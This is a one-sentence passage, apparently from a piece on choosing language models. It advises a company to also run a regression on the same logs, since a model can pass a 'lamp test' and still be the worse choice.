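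The company should also run a regression on the same logs, because a language model can pass the lamp test and still be the worse choice for the job.
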